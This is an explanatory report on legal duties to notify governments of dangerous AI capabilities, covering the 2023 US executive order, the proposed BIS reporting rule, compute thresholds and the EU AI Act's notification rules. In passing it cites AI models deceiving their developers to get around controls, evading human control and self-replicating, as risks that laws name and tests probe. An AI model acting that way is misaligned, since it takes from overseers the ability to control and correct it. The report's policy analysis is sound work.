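# Duties to notify governments of dangerous AI capabilities before any harm occurs

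## What it means to report a capability rather than an incident

Governments have begun to require developers of the most advanced AI models to report certain dangers to them. A report can concern a capability or an incident. A developer may test a new model before release and find that it can help an amateur make a biological weapon, although nobody has used it for that. Or somebody may already have used a model in an attack, as in the state-sponsored espionage campaign that Gomez, Harré and colleagues took as a test case in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (2026). The authorities may learn of an attack on their own because it leaves victims and evidence, but a test result sits on the developer's computers. In *Message Incoming*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) asked whether a laboratory with such a finding would tell the world,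 notify the government in confidence or quietly patch the model before release.

A capability-triggered duty is a legal obligation to tell a government what a model, material or plant can do, for example by reporting a test result, whether or not harm has occurred. An incident-triggered duty is an obligation to report something that has happened, such as an attack, an injury, a loss of control over a model or a theft of its weights (the numbers that training produces, which are needed to run a copy). An incident need not cause harm, so a theft of weights counts even if the thief never uses them.

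Most incident laws require a report only after harm has occurred. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, defines a "serious incident" mainly by harm that has already happened. California's 2025 law, SB 53, does not require harm when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Gomez and colleagues argue that waiting for confirmed harm leaves a gap, because a developer can see its model helping a user with a weapon but cannot see what the user does next outside the developer's systems, where any harm would happen. They would escalate such an event at once, and they cite the World Health Organization's rules, under which even one case of smallpox requires notice.

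A near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, falls between a capability and a harmful incident. Writers disagree about how to classify it. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, reserve "incident" for actual harm and class near misses as "hazards", their word for anything that could plausibly lead to an incident. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as incidents and distinguish four levels. A hazard is a condition of the system, and a situation arises when that condition meets the outside world. Near misses come next, followed by harm events, in which harm occurs. Under this scheme, a dangerous capability is a hazard because nothing has happened yet.

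Reporting rules tend not to cover near misses. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found no instrument with a binding duty to report one. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, defines the term, but the quickest way for a near miss to reach the regulator is through an update to the developer's own safety documents. That route applies only if the developer has reasonable grounds to think its case for accepting the model's risk no longer holds, so the near miss matters as evidence about the model.

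Under a duty to report incidents, a company bears the cost of reporting only when something goes wrong, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), and regulators learn about threats without listing every possible harm in advance. A duty to report capabilities usually has neither advantage, because someone must decide beforehand which abilities count as dangerous, and the developer must pay for tests that may find nothing.

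### The case for early notice

The argument for reporting dangerous capabilities before they cause harm took shape in 2023, when Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues published *Frontier AI Regulation*. Its 24 authors came from universities, research institutes and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. *Frontier AI Regulation* argued that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unpredictably and go unnoticed, that safeguards on a released model can fail, and that models spread quickly. One of its examples was LLaMA, a language model that Meta offered only to approved researchers in February 2023. Within a week, users had posted its weights on several websites. A developer can't recall a model once other people have copies, and thieves can take one even before release, so a report made only after someone is injured may come too late to contain the model. The paper therefore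 proposed registration and reporting requirements that would give regulators information about models still in development.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scheme for what developers should report and to whom. It argues that developers are the first to learn what their models can do, while governments are best placed to address some of the resulting risks. A company can retrain or withhold its own model, but it cannot, for example, order every DNA manufacturer to screen its customers' purchases. Government experts who received a report of new biological or cyber capabilities could propose further tests or protective measures. The scheme lists evidence of dangerous capabilities separately from incidents and near misses, and would have developers report both. The paper also warns that a legal obligation to disclose test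 results may deter some developers from testing rigorously, and suggests protecting companies from legal liability that arises from what they report.

### The six parts of a reporting duty

Reporting duties differ in what triggers them, how long the developer has to report, who receives the notice, what it must contain, who else may see it, and what the government may do with it.

The trigger is the fact that brings the duty into force, and the clock is the time allowed for the report. For an incident, the clock normally starts when the developer discovers the event. A capability has no such obvious starting point, because a model can have it for months before anybody tests for it. Kolt and colleagues left open whether reports should be due a set time before or after release, or when a model crosses a capability or risk threshold, which may be harder to define. Before training, the model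 does not yet exist, and Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) warn in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, that a notice sent then may be of limited value for assessing risk.

Kolt and colleagues want reports to go to a recipient that can keep secrets, understand the technology, act on what it learns and stay independent. They suggest that cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies might each take the reports in their own field. The content can range from a bare statement that a model has passed some capability threshold, which identifies a model to watch, to full test results, which show the agency what to prepare for.

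Capability reports need careful handling because one explaining how a model helped to design a pathogen could help someone make the pathogen, and it may also contain trade secrets. Anderljung and colleagues recommended that governments collect only what they clearly need, set rules for how long they keep it, and let few people see it. A government that receives a notice might only file it, or it might share it with other agencies, audit the developer or restrict the model. These powers affect how candid developers will be. Wei and Heim reviewed reporting systems in nine US industries and found that few serve both to learn from events and to hold companies accountable for them. The two aims often call for opposite designs, because the threat of a fine can discourage reporting.

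### Three kinds of trigger

Lawmakers can tie a duty to report a capability to a proxy, a capability threshold or the developer's own risk assessment. A proxy is something measurable that stands in for the danger. In AI law it is usually training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, and the duty applies above a set amount called a compute threshold. A capability threshold is a level of measured or judged ability at a dangerous task, such as designing a pathogen. A risk assessment also estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be.

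*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes what lawmakers gain and lose by basing thresholds on compute, capabilities or risk. Compute is easy to measure and to forecast early, but it is a very imperfect guide to risk. Capabilities are a better guide, and they are easier to evaluate than risk itself. Risk estimates are the most principled basis for a decision but the least reliable. US aviation rules can limit the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour, but nobody can yet estimate AI risks with anything like that confidence. The paper therefore advises companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, but to rely mainly on the latter. It also warns that risk thresholds may encourage artificially low estimates. This is a greater concern when the company making the estimate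 would also have to file the report.

California already requires large frontier developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026). Large frontier developers are companies that train models near the limit of current capability, as each law defines them. Internal use means a developer's use of its own model inside the company, including before public release.

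A law that uses capability thresholds can set different levels for reporting and for stopping work. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which concerns a hypothetical government-led effort to build very powerful AI, argues that the reporting threshold should be lower than the point at which risk becomes unacceptable. This gives the government time to decide how to respond before that point is reached.

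Governments have nonetheless relied on compute because people often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

### How to count training compute

Regulators count training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. A simple approximation gives the total for most language models:

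C = 6ND

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens (the words and fragments of words in the training text). Erben and colleagues explain that the model performs roughly two operations per parameter to process each token, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more, for a total of six operations per parameter per token.

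Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but below the 10^26 in the 2023 US executive order, so the model would fall under a European duty but not an American one.

The figures are close to those of a real model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for which the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6 per cent. For a "mixture-of-experts" model, which uses only part of its network for each token, N should include only the parameters in use.

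Developers can also estimate the number of operations from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the training time and the share of that speed they achieve, which is typically between 20 and 60 per cent. Meta used 16,384 chips, each capable of nearly 10^15 operations per second. At 40 per cent of top speed, such a cluster would need about nine weeks to perform 3.6 × 10^25 operations. Developers can apply both methods to a training plan, so they can know before training starts roughly where a model will fall relative to a legal threshold. But Erben and colleagues report that the two estimates can differ by up to a factor of two when some inputs are guesses, so the methods could place a borderline model on opposite sides of the threshold.

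The amount of compute used to train a model does not measure its abilities in biology or hacking. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) notes that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk. Regulators therefore use compute thresholds as an initial filter to decide which developers must examine their models more closely.

### Evaluations, red-teaming and uplift

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. The evaluators choose a harmful task, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in software, and try to get the model to perform it. Much of this work is red-teaming, which is structured adversarial testing meant to find a model's dangerous abilities and the failures of its safeguards. A refusal is weak evidence that the model lacks an ability, because a cleverer prompt may bring it out.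 For this reason the EU's Code of Practice, in Kodama and Chen's summary, says that evaluators should have adequate access, which may include versions of the model with minimal safeguards.

A model that can answer a dangerous question may not add to the danger, since the answer might also be in a library. Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have. Suppose novices with a search engine complete 20 per cent of the steps in a laboratory procedure, and similar novices who also have the model complete 50 per cent. The uplift is 30 percentage points. Anderljung and colleagues would call a capability dangerous only if access to it significantly raises the risk of harm above what it would be without that access. On that view, a model can become less dangerous as the information spreads by other routes or as society's defences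 improve.

A model can also become more dangerous after its developer has tested it. Users found that telling a language model to reason step by step made it much better at solving problems, and customers can add abilities by training a model further on their own data or connecting it to other software. Although finding a dangerous ability in a test is strong evidence that it exists, finding none may mean only that nobody has yet tried the right method. Anderljung and colleagues therefore proposed that developers repeat a lighter version of the risk assessment regularly after release, for example every three months.

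## The 2023 US executive order and its proposed reporting rule

For just under a year, from January 2024 to January 2025, companies building the largest AI models in the United States had to report on them to the federal government. This duty came from section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. An executive order instructs federal agencies, so this one did not bind the companies directly. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose the duty on every company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "potential dual-use foundation model".

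### A definition based on capability

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military applications. The order defines a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels), has at least tens of billions of parameters, and works across a wide range of contexts. The model must also perform at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does.

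The order gives three examples of such tasks. A model might substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws across many targets. Or it might evade human control through deception. The list is introduced by "such as", so other dangers could also count.

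A model met the definition even if its developer had trained it to refuse dangerous requests or released it with other safeguards. The definition also covered models that were harmless as released but that a user could easily retrain for a dangerous purpose.

But the definition doesn't set a level of performance that counts as high, or specify how much easier a weapon must become before a model has "substantially" lowered the barrier. Properly measuring this second effect, known as uplift, takes experiments with people. Before testing, a company would not know whether its model met the definition, and it might not know afterwards either.

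### A trigger based on compute

The order required the Commerce Secretary to set, and regularly update, the "technical conditions" that determined which models and computing clusters companies had to report. The Secretary first had to consult the State, Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence. Until the Secretary set these conditions, interim ones applied, and for most models the only interim condition was the amount of compute.

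The threshold for most models was 10^26 operations in training. For models trained mainly on DNA, protein or other biological sequence data, it was 10^23. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report them, even if they did not train models. A cluster counted if its machines were in a single data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second and had a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second.

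At full speed, a cluster of that size would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. Real training runs are slower, and at 40 per cent of top speed the same work would take 29 days. The 16,384 chips that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B had about a sixth of the capacity that made a cluster reportable, but at 40 per cent of top speed they could pass 10^26 operations in about six months. A developer could therefore train a reportable model on a cluster below the reporting threshold by training for longer.

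The gap between the definition and the reporting trigger mattered most for a dangerous model below the compute threshold. Suppose a company trained a general model with 5 × 10^25 operations, half the threshold, and its testers then found that the model gave novices effective help in making a pathogen. If the model had tens of billions of parameters, it would meet every part of the order's definition, but the company would not have to report it because the interim conditions limited the duty to models above 10^26 operations. A company whose model took 2 × 10^26 operations would have to report it even if no test found a dangerous capability. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, observed in a report on models with openly available weights that not all foundation models display dual-use capabilities.

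For biology, by contrast, the 10^23 threshold seems to cover models that the definition leaves out. A model trained mainly on DNA sequences has hardly been trained on "broad data", and many specialised models have far fewer than tens of billions of parameters.

The order covered planned training as well as finished models, which explains why compute was a trigger but not why it was the only one. The phrase "technical conditions" seems broad enough for Commerce to have added another trigger, such as a red-team result showing a serious biological or cyber capability, regardless of the compute used.

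Section 4.2(c) went further in using training compute as a proxy for capability. It told Commerce to propose regulations requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who rented their machines to train a large model with "potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". Until Commerce set its own criteria, the order treated a model as having those capabilities, without requiring anyone to examine what it could do, if its training took more than 10^26 operations on a cluster of the reportable size.

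### What companies had to report

Companies above the threshold had to describe their current and planned training and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They also had to disclose who owned and possessed their models' weights, and the physical and digital security around those weights. The government could use this information to anticipate powerful models and judge how easily someone might steal them, but not to determine whether they were dangerous.

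Evidence of danger would come from the red-team results, which companies had to hand over with a description of what they had done to make the model safer. The order tied this requirement to testing guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce agency, had 270 days to write. In the meantime, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run in four areas:

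- whether the model made it easier for groups or individuals other than states to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
- whether it could discover software vulnerabilities and develop ways to exploit them
- whether it could use software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- whether it could replicate itself or spread

These areas do not quite match the dangers in the definition. They omit chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and include self-replication instead of deception. More importantly, the interim duty covered only tests that a company "has conducted". A company that had never tested its model's knowledge of pathogens had no biological results to report, and section 4.2 did not order it to run the tests, so developers decided which dangerous capabilities to look for.

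Section 4.2 also gave Commerce no power to delay or forbid a model's release after reading a worrying report, and its reporting provisions set no safety standard that a model had to meet before release. Officials sometimes implied otherwise. In January 2024, Carrier Management (2024), an insurance trade publication, quoted Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, as saying that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" and that companies had to "meet that bar".

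### The survey of January 2024

Commerce gave the work to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls and studies the industries that supply the military. On 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), the rule that BIS proposed in the Federal Register later that year, gives the survey's date and recipients. A White House fact sheet, quoted by the law firm Mintz (2024), emphasised that the government was compelling developers to report information, "especially AI safety test results".

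The public knows little about how companies answered the survey. The Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) confirms that companies had reported their red-team safety test results, their plans to train powerful models and the large computing clusters they possessed. It does not name the companies or describe any result. When the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* reviewed the requirements some months into the scheme, Commerce had published no details of them. The survey therefore shows that companies would comply with such a demand, but outsiders cannot tell whether it gave the government any warning it would not otherwise have had.

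### The proposed rule of September 2024

The order called for information "on an ongoing basis", which a single survey could not provide, so in September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a permanent rule requiring regular reports. Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary responsible for the rule, described its aim as "a system to identify capabilities emerging at the frontier of AI research" in the bureau's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024).

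The trigger was still compute. BIS kept the main threshold and changed the other two.

| What the threshold covered | Executive order, October 2023 | BIS proposal, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Most models | More than 10^26 operations in training | More than 10^26 operations in a training run |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations in training | Left to a separate survey |
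| Computing clusters | 10^20 operations per second, links above 100 Gbit/s, one data centre | More than 10^20 operations per second, links above 300 Gbit/s, no single-site condition |

The proposal counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, in line with the usual formula for training compute. Its definition of "training" covered every process by which a model learns from data, including the later fine-tuning that shapes how it responds to users.

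Any "covered US person" had to file a report if it carried out a training run above the threshold, acquired a large enough cluster, or planned to do either within six months. The term applied to American citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under American law, including their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. Universities and non-profit research centres were not exempt. A foreign company training a model abroad would normally not have to report, even if it later offered the model to American customers.

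The proposed rule would have required filers to email BIS a quarterly notice by 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January each year. Each notice would cover the next six months, so the one due on 15 April would list every qualifying activity planned up to 15 October. The notice would only have to identify the training run or cluster.

After receiving a notice, BIS would send the company questions seeking detailed information. The questions would have to address the subjects in the executive order, such as security and red-team results, and could cover others. The company would have 30 days to answer. If BIS found a notice or an answer incomplete, the company would have 14 days to send a corrected version, and BIS could repeat the demand until it was satisfied. If BIS asked for clarification of an answer, the company would have seven days to respond and could request an extension.

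Under the proposed rule, a company with nothing more to report had to confirm this each quarter for seven consecutive quarters. After that, it did not have to report again until it had a new qualifying activity.

Under this timetable, the government would learn of training early but could learn of a dangerous capability late. A company planning a large training run for August would notify BIS in April and answer questions in May or June, before there was any model to test. Suppose it finished training in November, found a dangerous biological capability in early December and released the model, with safeguards, before Christmas. It would have answered BIS's questions about its October notice before the tests. Its next notice would not be due until 15 January, and it would then have 30 days to answer any questions from BIS, so the test result might reach the government in mid-February, some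 weeks after the public release. BIS could perhaps have got the result sooner with a well-timed follow-up question, but the discovery would not itself trigger a reporting deadline.

The proposed rule might have covered some dangerous models below the compute threshold, but only at some companies. Once a company had filed a notice about one large training run, the draft required BIS to ask about the red-team results of "any" dual-use foundation model the company had developed. The draft defined that term by capability and did not mention compute in the definition, so under that wording BIS could have asked a company with one very large model about its smaller ones too. However, the rule's introduction suggests a narrower reading, because it describes the duty as applying to models that meet the department's technical conditions. Under either reading, a company with no training run or cluster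 above the thresholds would never receive the questions.

### Numbers, burden and confidentiality

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, all of them well-resourced technology firms. It noted that the lowest compute threshold for models was above all or virtually all models then in use, so the rule was aimed at the next generation. BIS put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months of one person's full-time work, which costs little compared with a training run on this scale.

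BIS called the companies' answers "extremely sensitive" and promised to treat everything it received as confidential under the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law on which the scheme was based. The Act forbids the government to publish such information unless the President determines that withholding it would be contrary to the national defence. BIS had not settled how to keep test results safe, and it asked the public how it should collect and store the material.

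Some commenters wanted the rule to require more. *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, urged BIS to widen the quarterly reports to give a truer picture of red-teaming and safety practices. It also proposed a confidential channel for employees to report to the government and a registry of large collections of chips. The employee channel would have addressed BIS's reliance on each company's own account of its test results, which longer questionnaires could not fix.

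### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

Congress had passed no law requiring AI companies to report to the government, so Biden used the Defense Production Act, which Congress enacted during the Korean War to let the President steer private industry towards military needs. The AI duty relied on section 705, in Title VII, which lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the Act. The Act's best-known powers are in Title I, which lets the government require companies to fill its orders first and allocate scarce materials.

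Critics thought this stretched a defence law too far. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, pointed out that the order used a Cold War statute to impose testing and reporting requirements on AI models. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing Should Prompt Congressional Reevaluation* warned that overusing the Act would jeopardise its legitimate use in real crises, and urged Congress to consider reforms before renewing it. According to the Institute for Law & AI, others argued that the Act concerns production, not restriction, or that AI was not a national emergency.

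The government replied that section 705 expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. BIS had long used it for "industrial base assessments", which are surveys of sectors that the military depends on, and had studied the AI sector this way in 1994. Its proposed rule presents the AI reporting duty as another such study. Makers of aircraft, tanks and satellites were building AI models into their products, so the government needed to know who was developing the most capable models, whether they worked reliably and whether an enemy could sabotage them. It also had to prepare the defence industry for adversaries who might use the models to develop weapons. On this account, the government could use red-team results about pathogens to learn which countermeasures it may need to pay for.

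The reply seems strong against the claim that the Act is only about production, since section 705 concerns information and restricts nothing. The Institute for Law & AI's memo also found the public arguments against the order's legality "legally dubious". It gave more weight to the concern that, unlike earlier surveys, which were snapshots of an industry, this duty would continue indefinitely and in peacetime. When Congress renewed the Act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush objected that even ordinary peacetime surveys under section 705 intruded on American businesses. His remark has no legal force, but it shows how far the 2023 order went beyond earlier practice. The order's questions about self-replication and biological weapons also differed greatly from the usual ones about employment, supply chains and finances.

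No court settled the matter; nobody had filed a lawsuit when the institute wrote, and the order did not last much longer. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the AI company Anthropic to supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, judged that Hegseth was probably invoking the far more coercive powers of Title I, although Republicans had called Biden's reporting duty "overreach". Rozenshtein also thought that Biden's precedent made it harder for a company to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all.

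Another drawback of basing a permanent duty on the Act was that most of it expires unless Congress renews it. The Congressional Research Service lists the few sections that do not expire, and section 705 is not among them, so the reporting duty would have depended on renewal even if Biden's order had survived. The Act was due to lapse in September 2025. Congress extended it that November to 30 January 2026, and later through September 2026. A House committee approved a longer renewal by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*.

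### Revocation and the fate of the rule

President Donald Trump revoked the order through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. This removed the instruction to collect reports but left in place section 705 and the older order delegating that section's powers to Commerce. BIS could still have surveyed AI developers, but it no longer had a presidential order to do so.

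The proposed rule was not final at that point. Months later, Commerce's spring 2025 agenda still listed it among rules awaiting a final version, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). This probably reflects a delay in updating the agenda more than an intention to proceed, since the draft existed to carry out an order that Trump had already cancelled.

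The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for 2026 does not list the proposed reporting rule among the main actions planned by BIS, although it still mentions industrial surveys as part of the bureau's work. A summary of Commerce's agenda by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg does not include the rule among pending, completed or withdrawn measures, but the summary covers only rules that affect international trade, so the omission does not prove that BIS formally withdrew it. There is no sign that BIS ever issued a final version.

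There is no public evidence that companies kept reporting under section 4.2 after the revocation. Some may have continued to share test results with the government by agreement, and the scheme that Trump created in 2026 under Executive Order 14409 is also voluntary.

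## The EU AI Act's two-week notification, and South Korea's reporting duty

The American duty lasted less than a year because it depended on a presidential order. The European Union put its version in a statute, the AI Act, which since 2 August 2025 has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive. Developers based outside the EU have the same duty if they offer their models there. As in the American rule, the duty is triggered by compute, but the threshold is a tenth as high.

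The notice gives the amount of compute used to train a model and is often due before training starts. The developer describes the model's capabilities later, in documents it prepares for release.

### Which models count

The duty covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Under the current text of Article 51, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model is in this group if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale risk from such capabilities, for example to public health or security.

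High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. This definition compares a model with other models and does not mention weapons or hacking. A model could help novices make a pathogen and still fall outside the definition if the most advanced models were far more capable. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) confirm that the Commission has not set a fixed level of capability and expects the threshold to change over time.

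Because models are difficult to rank before anyone has tested them, Article 51 adds a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training takes more than 10^25 operations in total. *Recital 111*, a European Commission page containing part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives the usual reason for relying on compute: people may understand a model's full range of abilities only after its release. Under the preamble, 10^25 is an initial threshold that the Commission should adjust as algorithms and hardware improve, and supplement with standard tests of ability, called benchmarks.

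All this applies only to general-purpose models. As a rough guide, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training takes more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that can do only a narrow set of tasks does not count even if its training exceeds that threshold, as with the guidelines' example of a weather model trained with 10^24 operations. By the same logic, the duty would not cover a model that only designs proteins or DNA sequences, although the American order set a lower threshold for such models.

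### When the two weeks begin

Under the Act, a provider (a developer that puts a model on the market) must notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks", according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. The two weeks start when the model meets the condition in Article 51 or when "it becomes known that it will be met", whichever comes first.

Suppose a training run lasts 100 days and uses 3.6 × 10^25 operations at a steady rate. It uses 3.6 × 10^23 a day, so it passes 10^25 on day 28. If the two-week period started only then, the notice would be due on day 42, with more than half of the training still to come.

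But the developer will normally have known the total long before day 28, because using thousands of chips for 100 days takes planning. The Commission therefore expects providers to estimate the total before the main training run starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two weeks begin when the estimate is finished. A developer that finished its estimate on 1 March and started training on 1 April would have to notify the Commission by 15 March, before the model existed. If it waited until the run passed 10^25 on 28 April and then took two weeks, its notice would be 58 days late.

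A developer whose estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking its compute use, during training and for as long as the model is in service. Suppose it planned a run of 8 × 10^24 operations and later decided to add 4 × 10^24 to improve the model's reasoning. The total would be 1.2 × 10^25, and the two-week notification period would start when the developer knew the extra training would take the model over the threshold.

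The Commission wants the notice to give the estimated compute, to two significant figures, and describe how the provider worked it out. It does not ask for test results or a list of dangerous abilities, and the provider may not have either at this stage.

The duty took effect on 2 August 2025. Companies that by then had models finished, in training or planned for release had until 16 August to notify. For models already on the EU market by 2 August 2025, companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act's other requirements.

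### What counts towards the total

The Act counts "cumulative" compute, which covers more than the main training run. Providers should include later fine-tuning and the compute they use to generate private training data, even data they throw away. If a developer has a model write 100 sample answers and trains on the best 10, the compute used to write all 100 answers counts. If it merges two existing models, the compute used to build both models counts.

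Providers can leave out compute that does not add to the model's abilities, such as the compute used for red-teaming, so a company does not move closer to the threshold by testing more. They can also leave out failed experiments and the training of a "parent" model whose outputs they use to teach a smaller one, a technique called distillation.

Estimates need to be accurate only to within 30 per cent. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 in good faith might actually use 1.17 × 10^25, and would have to notify once its monitoring showed that the model would pass the threshold.

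### Models that other companies modify

Many companies take somebody else's model and train it further. Such a company becomes a provider in its own right only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification takes more than a third of the compute used for the original. When the original developer trains its own model further, the Commission treats the result as the same model and adds the new compute to the old.

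For a model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations, the cutoff is therefore 1.2 × 10^25. A company that uses more than that to modify the model has a new model with systemic risk and must send its own notice. If the company does not know how much compute the original took and cannot estimate it, the cutoff should be a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24. So a company that uses 4 × 10^24 operations to modify a model trained with 10^26 has to notify only if it doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it.

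The Commission admits that few modifications are currently this large, and chose the rule with future modifications in mind. The rule is poorly suited to the modifications most likely to add one dangerous skill. A company might use 5 × 10^23 operations to train the same model, originally trained with 3.6 × 10^25, on virology papers. Even if the company then found in tests that the model had become much better at helping people make pathogens, it would not have to notify anyone, because the added training would be far below the one-third threshold.

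### Contesting the label, and designation by the Commission

A provider can argue in its notice that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite passing the threshold, usually by showing that it is less capable than the most advanced models. The provider carries the burden of proof and should supply actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission also strongly advises it to describe the model's design, training data and expected use of tools. In this procedure, the Commission therefore asks for evidence of a model's capabilities only from providers that want to show it is not very capable.

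The Commission won't accept safeguards as evidence that a model doesn't pose a risk. If a model could give dangerous help but refuses to, the provider should count the refusals as part of its work to reduce the risk. The American order also covered models with safeguards.

A provider that contests the label must still meet its duties until the Commission accepts its argument and tells it so. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer. If the facts behind a decision to accept the argument change substantially, the provider must notify the Commission again.

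The Commission can also apply the label itself by choosing to "designate" a model, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises it. The criteria are in Annex XIII. Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists four measures of scale and type: the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, the compute, and the kinds of input and output. The other criteria cover test results, autonomy, access to tools and the number of users. Under the Annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU can use it. The European Commission says in its published answers to common questions that autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

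A provider whose model is designated has to meet the Act's requirements from the day it learns of the decision. But if the model had already passed the threshold and the provider never gave notice, the Commission can designate the model, treat the duties as having applied since the day it passed the threshold, and fine the provider.

A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation once six months have passed since the decision. The request must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since then. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

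The last paragraph of Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. Such a list would let outsiders check whether a company had notified the Commission of a model they knew to be large. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* page gives an email address for notifications but names no notified models. There is no public sign that the Commission has designated a model on its own initiative.

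### What follows the notice

Article 55 requires a provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, and document the results. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and other attacks, and report serious incidents. The American order's reporting rules, by contrast, did not make testing compulsory.

The Act does not specify the tests. Most large developers follow the Code of Practice, which the Commission and the member states have accepted as an adequate way to comply. Its chapter on safety and security requires signatories to examine four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Kodama and Chen list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show the Commission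 by other means that it complies. The Commission warns that companies in that position should expect more requests for information and for access to their models, because it will know less about what they are doing.

Signatories send the AI Office, the Commission department that oversees these models, two main documents. The safety and security framework describes how the company tests its models and decides whether their risks are acceptable. It defines risk tiers by capability and estimates when one of the company's models will exceed the highest tier any of them has reached so far. The company must finalize the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. It must then give the AI Office access within five business days.

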